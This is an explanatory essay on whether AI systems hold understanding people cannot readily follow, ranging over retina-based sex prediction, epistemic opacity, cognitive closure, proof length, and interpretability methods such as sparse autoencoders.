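# Machine-generated understanding that people cannot readily follow: AI as a supplement to human understanding

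## What does it mean for a machine to hold understanding that people lack?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce predictions, designs, game strategies and mathematical proofs that are correct for reasons people cannot easily follow. Philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians are asking whether these systems use ideas that people do not have, whether people could learn such ideas, and what a correct result is worth until people understand it.

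Eye medicine offers a modest example. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a program on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). The program could then tell men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97 in two further groups of patients. AUC is the chance that a program scores a random man and a random woman in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Eye specialists had not known of any such difference. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 with their own program, and wrote that retina specialists cannot readily do the task (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). According to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, ophthalmologists do no better than chance at it (*AI-Assisted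 identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025).

Nobody can yet say in full what these programs respond to. Heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influence the output, pointed Poplin and colleagues to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But Delavari and colleagues caution that a heat map marks a region without showing which feature in it influenced the output. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which fits a statistical formula to 42 measurable features chosen in advance, including colours, the angles of the main blood vessels and the shape of the disc. Women's discs, for instance, tend to be more oval, and their vessels run closer to the centre of vision. The formula gave the right sex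 for 80.4% of people over 40.

That explanation is partial, but it may be better than it looks. Yamashita and colleagues compare their figure with 97% for AI, but the 97% is an AUC, not the share of correct answers. The program that Korot and colleagues trained was right 86.5% of the time on its main test, in a different population. Even so, two methods can score alike while relying on different features, and Yamashita and colleagues still call the features behind the AI prediction "elusive".

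The program's output is mostly correct, judging by patients' records, but people can only partly understand how it arises. They have learned from it that male and female retinas differ in ways a photograph records, but very little about why. Whether the output is correct, whether people can understand how it arises, and whether it adds to their understanding are separate questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the other two.

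### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers have long studied the difference between knowing a fact and understanding why it is true. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did. One answer, with roots in Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause. Grimm's survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), shows how little effort knowledge can take by comparison. A person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, while knowing almost nothing about rain. Knowledge is also easy to pass on, since a passenger who is told that the next train arrives at 4:15 then knows it. But students can take in every sentence of a teacher's explanation of diabetes and still not understand it, because they miss how the parts connect.

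On a view shared by the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, those students lack an ability. People who understand something can apply it to new cases and draw new inferences from it. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect another. De Regt and Dennis Dieks turned this idea into a test for scientific theories, and Krenn and colleagues' *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies the test to AI. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands gases, for example, expects a sealed can to burst in a fire without having to calculate the pressure. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a good way of plotting data, as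 well as an explanation, can make a model easier to reason about.

De Regt also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which he thinks is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could plausibly produce the same feeling, so a learner's report that it "made sense" is weak evidence that the learner understood it.

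Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan disagree that understanding is special in this way. They argue that the abilities in question are ordinary ones, which plain knowledge needs too. Some understanding also seems to pass by word of mouth. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands why. Grimm attributes this to the background the listener already has. Likewise, a correct explanation from a machine may be enough for people who have the concepts to understand it. Others would have to take it on trust, with only a dim sense of how the reason connects to what it explains.

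Understanding is a grasp of why or how something is so. A person shows it by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and predicting what would change it. An observer can test these abilities without settling the debate over how special they are.

### Inside a neural network

The retina programs are neural networks, which are long sequences of mathematical operations that turn input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into an output, such as the probability that the eye belongs to a man. The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at random values. The network that Poplin and colleagues used has about 22 million of them. During training, software repeatedly compares the output for each photograph with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. No engineer writes a rule for telling the sexes apart, so any rule the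 network uses is in its parameters.

Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers. A representation is a stable pattern in these numbers that tracks some distinction and affects what the network does. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which looks for teachable chess ideas inside the game program AlphaZero, gives a more exact account. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The concept of a beak, for example, helps a learner identify birds. The paper also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. A list of a thousand intermediate numbers fixes a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and if the network represents beaks, pictures with beaks should lie further in some direction through that space than pictures without them. The paper calls this assumption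 strong. It has held up well in practice, though a search that relies on it will miss any concept that the network stores in another form.

Interpretability is the research that studies what an AI system represents and computes inside. Heat maps are among its simpler tools.

### Does the machine itself understand?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" on whether language models, the AI systems that produce text, understand what they read and write. The classic argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. In 1990, Stevan Harnad recast the problem as learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and argued that at some point the symbols have to connect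 to something outside language.

Ability-based accounts, by contrast, hold that a machine understands if it behaves in the right ways and does well on tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sets out such accounts but finds good reasons to doubt whether apparent understanding is genuine. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that current models have substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains" but lack the body, the continuous learning and the stable internal state that a human kind of understanding would need.

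Some writers define scientific understanding partly by whether it can be shared with people. Krenn and colleagues propose, as one condition for scientific understanding in an AI system, that it can transfer what it understands to a human expert. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, likewise treat understanding as something that people communicate so that others can rebuild it in their own minds, and they doubt that present AI tools have it. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) leaves open whether an AI system must itself understand in order to bring people new understanding, since human and machine belief systems may differ, but it still requires the system to be able to communicate.

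Because of that last point, most of the dispute can stay open. The retina network handles new photographs, which is one of the three signs of understanding, but it offers no explanation, and nobody has shown that it could predict what would change the result. Many would deny that it understands anything, but it may still contain something that people could learn from. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A reader can use a map of Manhattan (the vehicle) to understand the layout of the streets (the object), even though the map itself understands nothing. A trained network might be a map in a notation that nobody has learned to read. On this cautious reading, saying that a machine "holds" understanding that people lack means that it contains such a map.

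The dispute matters more when someone proposes to let machines do the understanding for science as a whole. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) replies that understanding, unlike knowledge, requires inquirers to grasp things for themselves. It also makes a practical argument, independent of any view about machine minds, that confirming AI systems are reliable takes a check that does not rest wholly on those systems, and that for now such a check needs human understanding. This argument would lose its force if someone found an independent check that did not need human understanding.

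### Humphreys on extending human abilities

The philosopher Paul Humphreys worked on a version of this problem in computer simulation before neural networks became prominent. Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, compared computers with scientific instruments. Computers give people access to mathematics they could never work through by hand, much as telescopes give them access to things their eyes cannot detect. Constructive empiricists, who count only what the unaided senses register as observation, would object that an instrument such as a bubble chamber produces new things to see, in this case tracks, rather than extending anyone's sight. One could similarly argue that an AI result gives people one more thing to explain. Paul Thagard's review of the book is friendlier, but he suspects that it undervalues explanation relative to prediction. That concern has become common with AI.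 *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a science that predicts with extraordinary accuracy but no longer offers "a human-intelligible account of why the world is the way it is".

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when there is at least one "epistemically relevant" element of it that the person does not know at that time. The relevant elements are, roughly, the steps that bear on whether the output is justified. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a moment. One mathematician may need to see in full a step that another finds too trivial to need. The opacity also disappears if someone finds an exact solution to equations that a computer had been solving numerically.

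Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the relevant elements. He thought most simulations are opaque to humans in this sense, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

The definition requires knowledge of every relevant step, which is not the same as understanding. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow each molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but could not find turbulence or temperature in it. Trust does not require knowing every step either, since people can establish that a method is reliable without knowing how it works, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes. The same paper reports that the philosopher Kathleen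 Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code realises it, and how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. The engineers of the retina network could inspect its code and its training run, but they lacked an account of how the trained network functions as a whole.

From this Humphreys drew what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that "transcend our own abilities". Philosophers had long asked how people can know the world from a human point of view, but the theories and models in that older problem suited human minds because people had made them for their own use. Simulations have to suit the machine as well. Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems.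 Whoever was right about simulations, trained networks strengthen Humphreys's case, because a weather simulation starts from equations that physicists wrote and understand, whereas nobody wrote the rule in the retina network. Humphreys anticipated this possibility in a footnote, mentioning non-human conceptual categories and leaving open how far people could understand them.

### What machines know and what people know

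Schut and colleagues describe what machines know (M) and what humans know (H) as two overlapping sets, using "know" loosely to cover whatever each group's representations make possible. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know. H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only machines know, so understanding that machines hold and people lack would lie in M − H. Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research has looked only at the overlap and has tried to explain everything in M in terms that people already have.

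A machine can outperform people even if M − H is empty. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Early chess engines had only the first, applying human chess knowledge to far more variations than a player could examine. A win by such an engine is not evidence of a new idea, and the same caution applies to any AI system that can try millions of possibilities.

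The set picture is crude in some ways. Understanding comes in degrees, while a thing is either in a set or outside it. H might mean what one person knows, or what anyone knows. The contents of H also change over time. The fact that a retina shows signs of a person's sex was in M − H, if anywhere, until Poplin and colleagues published it, and it has been in the overlap since. How the network detects those signs is still mostly outside H. Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, distinguish machine findings that answer questions people were already asking from those that concern things people did not know they did not know, such as certain strategies in the board game Go. The retina result was of the second kind, since hardly anyone had thought to look for it. None of this shows that anything in M − H is permanently beyond human reach.

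### Why a result can be hard to follow

People may fail to follow a correct result because the process behind it is hidden, because the argument is too long, or because the argument uses concepts they do not have. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which reason applies.

The problem with the retina network is its hidden process. People can read all 22 million of its parameters, but because the numbers are unlabelled, a reader can't learn anything about ovals or vessels from them. Sometimes the process is hidden for a more ordinary reason, such as a company keeping a model's parameters secret. In either case, the grounds for a result can be open to inspection even when the process that found it is hidden. For example, a mathematician can read and check a proof without knowing how an AI system found it.

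Length is a different obstacle, and it is clearest in formal proofs. A formal proof is written so that a program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with defining it as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Given "P", "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", a checker accepts Q and then R, whatever the letters mean. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are software for writing and checking formal proofs, and a small part of the software, the kernel, decides whether each step is valid.

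This kind of checking, called verification, establishes that a result is correct, whether or not anyone understands why, though Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises further tests before people rely on Lean code written by an AI system. Verification also does not give a reader the argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them and convinced himself. Nothing in a formal proof is hidden, but the proof can be far too long to read. For example, Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the AI proof of that hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as millions of lines of code.

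An argument can also be baffling even when it is short and fully visible. A reader who has never studied calculus won't understand a line about derivatives, however patiently they reread it. If an AI system relies on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept (a machine-only concept), everyone is in that reader's position. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) considers a future in which people can test, verify or use what a system produces but lack the conceptual framework to see why it works. It compares this to the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*, in which a non-human intelligence has left its artefacts behind on Earth.

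In practice these obstacles are hard to tell apart. A proof may be enormous because nobody has tidied it or because it lacks a concept that would make it short, and a person who can't follow the proof has no quick way to find out which.

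## Are there ideas that people could never understand?

Someone who says that people cannot understand an idea may mean that no human mind could ever grasp it, even with unlimited time and help, that grasping it would take more time, memory or effort than anyone has, or only that nobody has grasped it yet. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. The features that let a program tell men's retinas from women's so far support only the third claim, since nobody has fully worked them out but researchers have known of the problem for less than ten years.

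Noam Chomsky made a related distinction between problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that for a true mystery the obstacle has to lie in the human mind. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that isn't a mystery in this sense, because an alien with a far better brain couldn't observe it either.

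### The case for fixed limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for permanent limits in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory exactly when its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. Human brains are biological organs too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be open to everything. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for a similar idea, that the human mind has built-in limits on the problems it can solve and hence on what it can know.

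McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary "Humean" mind, which can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived. It never perceives an atom, so it can't form the concept of one or understand any explanation that mentions atoms. It might still notice the things that atoms explain, and stay puzzled by them forever. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, but neither introspection nor brain science can lead people to the concept of that property.

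One argument that some ideas are beyond people starts from bats, which find their way by echolocation. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that people cannot know what a bat's experience is like. McGinn reasons that a full theory of how a bat's brain produces that experience would have to mention it, so people who can't grasp the experience couldn't understand the theory. Nagel was more hopeful, as McGinn acknowledges, and speculated that people might one day describe experience in objective terms. The argument is about experience, and it doesn't carry over easily to proofs, designs or game strategies, since following a proof, for example, doesn't require any particular sensation.

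In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Daniel Dennett (1991) accepts that some things may forever defy human understanding but finds the evidence for this case thin. He says the monkey is a bad example because it doesn't understand questions about electrons either, and isn't baffled by them. He asks for a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn responds to this kind of challenge in a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*. He suggests that people are "semi-closed" to the question of mind and brain, like children who ask why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. This is possible, but McGinn concedes that clear examples are hard to find, since giving one would mean stating a question that people cannot properly state.

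Vlerick and Boudry object on different grounds, arguing that McGinn offers mostly bewilderment as evidence. People can have a true theory without finding it intuitive. Physicists, for example, use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately, although the idea of a particle in two places at once defies most people's intuition. Those physicists understand a good deal, judged by their ability to explain, apply and predict. Someone who could only feed the equation to a computer and read off the answer would understand much less, and an AI system could well leave people in that position. Vlerick and Boudry admit that their answer to McGinn does not show that people can understand everything.

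### People as universal explainers

Dennett also argues that any claim about the limits of human thought has to take into account the language, notation, paper and now computers that people think with. Without such aids, a brain probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), describing people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this idea with the universality of computers. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. If minds are like that, a far more capable machine has more speed and storage than a person, but both can understand the same explanations, and people can add storage by writing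 things down.

The comparison is not enough to support Deutsch's claim. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand, but can do so without understanding it, as the person in Searle's Chinese Room follows every rule correctly and understands no Chinese. Deutsch's claim requires universality in understanding, which nobody has defined precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are sympathetic to the claim, suggest that some minds can understand any other mind in the same "explanatory complexity class", but they leave the definition of such a class to future work. That definition could be circular, because if the class is defined as the minds that can understand one another, the claim is merely true by definition.

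Language gives the optimists better support. Chomsky and Fodor both held that people can understand endlessly many sentences, and Dennett asks why these shouldn't include the sentences that solve the problem of free will. Readers can't understand a sentence if they lack the concepts in it, but people can learn concepts, and textbooks build hard ones out of easier ones. Fodor denied that people learn new concepts in this way. According to Dennett, Fodor thought every concept is innate, so Aristotle already had the concept of an airplane but never used it. Even if that were right, an innate stock of concepts that included airplanes and electrons might also include many that nobody has thought of yet.

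Neither optimists nor pessimists have shown whether people could, in principle, understand every idea. History seems to support the optimists, since every idea in modern physics was once beyond everyone. But this record is biased because it includes only ideas that people eventually understood.

### A proof too long to write

Much more is known about how much time and space reasoning can require. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published *A Curious Inference*, about an argument that is easily seen to be valid but whose proof in standard first-order logic is too long for anyone to write out. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) sets out the argument's five premises. In these premises, s(x) is the number after x, D is any property that numbers may have, and f is a function of two numbers.

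1. f(n, 1) = s(1), for every n.
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x.
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x.
4. D(1).
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)), for every x.

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), with 5 written as s(s(s(s(1)))).

The first three premises make f grow extremely fast. They give f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 3) is 16, f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of just five twos already exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, and f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4). By the last two premises, 1 has the property D, and if any number has it, so does the next.

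In first-order logic, one can make statements about all numbers, but not about all sets or properties of numbers. A first-order proof roughly has to compute f(5, 5) and then derive D(2) from D(1), D(3) from D(2), and so on up to D(f(5, 5)). Boolos proved that any such proof in the textbook system he chose contains at least f(4, 4) symbols.

The proof is short in second-order logic, which can also talk about all sets of numbers. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains a number, it also contains the next one. Let C be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. C is inductive. The proof goes as follows.

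- By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. Everything in C therefore has D.
- Applying f to members of C never leads out of C. Take first the row of values f(1, 1), f(1, 2) and so on. It starts at 2, which is in C, and each later value is two steps further along, so it is in C as well. Now suppose that the row for some n stays inside C. The row for n + 1 also starts at 2. By premise 3, each later value in it comes from applying row n to the value before, so it stays inside C too.
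- Since 5 is in C, so is f(5, 5). It therefore has D.

The argument does not require anyone to calculate f(5, 5). A reader who has followed it can see that it works equally well for f(6, 6) and would fail without premise 5. Ketland reports in *Some more curious inferences* (2005) that the second-order proof fills less than a page, even without abbreviations.

The concept of the smallest inductive set makes the shorter proof possible. Mathematicians routinely shorten proofs by establishing an intermediate result, a lemma, and reusing it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) explain in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that lemmas alone would not make the first-order proof manageable, because its language cannot express the concept that the lemmas need. Adding a theory of sets could give the same benefit.

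Kurt Gödel had found the general pattern in 1936. First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each level proves some statements that the level below can't prove at all. Gödel's speed-up theorem concerns statements that are provable at both levels. It says that for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many such statements whose shortest proof at the lower level is longer than g(l), where l is the length of their shortest proof at the higher level. If g(l) = 2ˡ, for example, such a statement with a shortest proof of 100 steps at the higher level needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps at the lower one.

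Finding the right concept takes some work. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several automated theorem provers for higher-order logic. The programs failed without help. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one for inductive sets and one applying the smallest such set to f, the programs discovered the necessary lemmas and found a short proof. People supplied the concept in that experiment, but a machine could also use a concept that people lack and that would make a proof short for them too.

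So the length of a proof in one vocabulary is a poor guide to whether people could understand the result. Still, not every long proof has a short version. In any fixed system strong enough for arithmetic, no computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of its statement. With such a formula, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every proof up to that limit, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. Some short statements therefore have enormous shortest proofs, and a new concept that shortens some of these proofs will leave others long.

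### Working memory and lifespan

Boolos's first-order proof is too long for anyone or anything to write down. People can follow only much shorter proofs, and even proofs of more ordinary facts can be too long for them. Ketland's 2005 paper gives the example that if 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them must share a house. The proof takes a few lines if it uses the concepts of number and function. A first-order proof that avoids numbers would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Reading 100 million symbols at one a second, eight hours a day, would take nine and a half years.

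By a similar estimate, reading a million lines of formal proof at ten seconds a line would take about 350 eight-hour days. According to Landymore, the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to millions of lines. One person could conceivably read it all in a career, but would probably not remember the beginning by the end. A team could divide the work, but then perhaps nobody would understand the whole proof.

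Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once, is a separate limit. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) puts it at about seven items and contrasts this with a machine that could hold a trillion. But a single item can cover many facts. "Applying f never leads out of C" is one item to someone who knows what C is, and it summarizes a huge number of separate facts. People can also write down details they can't keep in mind.

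Writing things down helps less when the details all interact. Suppose an outcome depended on fifty quantities at once, in a way that nobody could break into smaller groups. A person could calculate the outcome line by line and still have no sense of why it came out that way. If there are ideas that people can write down and check but couldn't understand with any feasible amount of effort, they may well be of this kind. The effort needed depends on the concepts and tools available, so it can also fall.

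### Distinctions that nobody can describe

*Xeno-Interpretability* compares how many properties a network's internal states have with how many of those properties people could describe. The internal state at any moment is a list of numbers. A property, in the broadest sense, is any set of these states, such as all those in which the tenth number is above 0.5.

A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or code. All finite strings can be arranged in a single numbered list, which makes them countable. Georg Cantor's theorem shows that if a network has infinitely many possible states, its properties are not countable. Given any numbered list of descriptions and an equally long list of different states, we can define a new property that includes the first state exactly when the first description leaves it out, the second state exactly when the second description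 leaves it out, and so on. This property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list fits it. Because the list can include every finite description, some properties have no finite description.

A real network stores its numbers to limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N. Each state either has a given property or doesn't, so there are 2ᴺ possible properties. Ten states, for example, give 1,024. Because the number of states is finite, anyone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. But a thousand 16-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, a figure with 4,817 digits, and most properties have no description much shorter than a yes or no for every state, so describing them is infeasible in practice.

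The argument is valid, but it establishes very little about trained models, because it would apply just as well to a thermostat. If temperature varies continuously, there are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and most of them have no description, but the thermostat uses only "below 19 degrees". *Xeno-Interpretability* also separates the sets that exist from the ones a model uses. It says that most such sets are arbitrary, and that it is an empirical question whether models use any that lack an adequate human counterpart.

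The infinite version excludes the cases that would matter. A network's code and parameters are a finite description of every distinction it computes, so it cannot be using a property that has no finite description. But as with the retina network, this description gives people almost no understanding. The remaining question is whether there is a shorter description in terms that people can learn.

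### Explanatory optimism and its opposite

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope that such a description exists as a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence is understandable to humans, if the intelligence falls within some suitable explanatory complexity class. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on what the paper calls alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which people could never understand. Calling a concept alien is a stronger claim than calling it machine-only in the sense used here, because people might later learn a machine-only concept.

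Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They argue instead that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, and that without it people may end up in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. Those are reasons to want the principle to be true. They come closer to evidence when they point out that a network that handles new cases well has found regularities in its data, and that regularities make a shorter description possible.

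Yampolskiy makes the contrary claim. He calls some decisions of an intelligent system unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls some incomprehensible, meaning that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of them. In his example, a lender's network weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. A report of all hundred, with the network's weights, would be exact but useless. Reporting only the top two would make the explanation readable but misstate how the decision arose.

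Yampolskiy tries to generalize this with a counting argument. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every ten-bit string its own shorter code. Yampolskiy argues that some decisions likewise have no explanation shorter than the full model. But the strings that can't be shortened are the ones without regularities, and a network that has learned something general is unlikely to contain them. Boolos's one-page proof is also exact and easy enough for people to follow, which contradicts Yampolskiy's claim that accuracy and comprehensibility must trade off for anything non-trivial.

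Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. If explanations are like proofs, some decisions would have no explanation. But a system reaches each decision by a finite computation, and a record of that computation always exists, even if it is unhelpful.

The claim about intelligence is harder to dismiss. Yampolskiy argues that some concepts may need more intelligence than any human has, and that a superintelligent machine could not explain them to people, just as a physicist could not explain quantum theory to a small child. Some students never grasp a topic despite years of help. But a child may come to understand quantum theory as an adult, and nobody has identified a concept that every adult with the right background fails to understand. Yampolskiy also allows that people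 might be able to follow such explanations "given infinite time", so the claim is more about how long understanding would take than about whether it is possible in principle.

Yampolskiy's case depends heavily on the 100% standard. Few scientific explanations meet it, and people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire without tracking each molecule. Under a looser standard, the disagreement is mostly about what trained networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Ten thousand such rules could be too many for a person to understand together, even if each was simple, and no new concept would help if they had nothing in common. People would have a better chance of learning from a network that relied on one unfamiliar but general idea, and researchers have begun to search trained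 models for such ideas.

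## Do AI systems use concepts that people do not have?

Researchers can find a pattern inside an AI system, and show that it affects what the system does, without knowing what the pattern means. *Xeno-Interpretability* calls finding the pattern "identification" and calls saying what it means "interpretation". This distinction makes it possible to search for a concept that only machines have, since nobody could say at the start what the concept is.

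The paper proposes three criteria. Researchers must be able to locate the pattern repeatedly across a defined range of inputs, altering it must change what the system does, and attempts to describe it must give weak or unstable results even though the pattern stays the same.

To test whether a pattern matters, researchers can strengthen it or replace it with a neutral value and see how the output changes. They also need to make an equally large change in a random direction, because almost any big disturbance affects a network somehow. And they should confirm the effect on fresh data, because comparing thousands of patterns with thousands of possible effects will turn up some striking pairs by luck. The effect could be one that means nothing to people, such as a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a".

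The requirement about description is the hardest to apply, because people may simply have failed to find a description that exists. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. Most observers would call this "overturned expectation". But if the feature ignored many overturned expectations and also responded to other things, the label would be wrong in a way that nobody could yet correct. The paper sketches a research programme rather than reporting a discovery, and it acknowledges that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. The criteria can therefore show that people lack a concept now, but not that they could never acquire it. For instance, the chess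 concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero were new to people but could be taught.

### Why searches mostly find familiar concepts

Most interpretability methods start from a concept that people already have, so they can't find one that nobody has named. A probe, for example, is a small program that learns to detect a property from a network's internal numbers, and someone has to supply examples labelled with that property. Similarly, to find a direction for flattery, researchers collect flattering and neutral responses and compare the internal states behind them.

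Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a stricter test for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must track a property and affect what the network does. Researchers must also be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't, by inserting the pattern. This test has the same problem, because someone has to specify the property before applying the test.

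Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already know. *Xeno-Interpretability* compares this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe, and warns that the findings may reflect where researchers have looked more than what the networks contain. The paper also acknowledges another explanation, which is that language models should contain many human concepts because they learn from text that people wrote and developers then adjust them using people's instructions and ratings. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to collect patterns without using labels and then count how many resist description. In practice, they tend to judge even label-free methods by whether the results are easy to label.

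Networks trained on data from unfamiliar sensors may be a better place than language models to look for concepts that people do not have. An electronic nose registers a smell as changing signals from an array of gas sensors, and some touch sensors record contact as images of a surface bending. A network trained on such signals could learn useful distinctions that match no human sense. But lacking a word for a distinction is not enough to show that people lack the concept. Russian, unlike English, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but an English speaker can see the difference and understand it from one sentence.

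### Sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each stage of processing, or layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Several tools turn activations into something people can read, which gives a rough check on how much of a model's internal activity people can describe.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of simpler parts. It converts an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the active features' directions, such as 2.1 × (direction 804) + 0.7 × (direction 15,312) + …. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. It doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each one most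 strongly and suggests a label.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoders, the largest of which had 34 million features, accounted for at least 65% of the activations' variance (their total squared variation around the average) and so missed up to 35%. Such losses can considerably weaken a model's predictions. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

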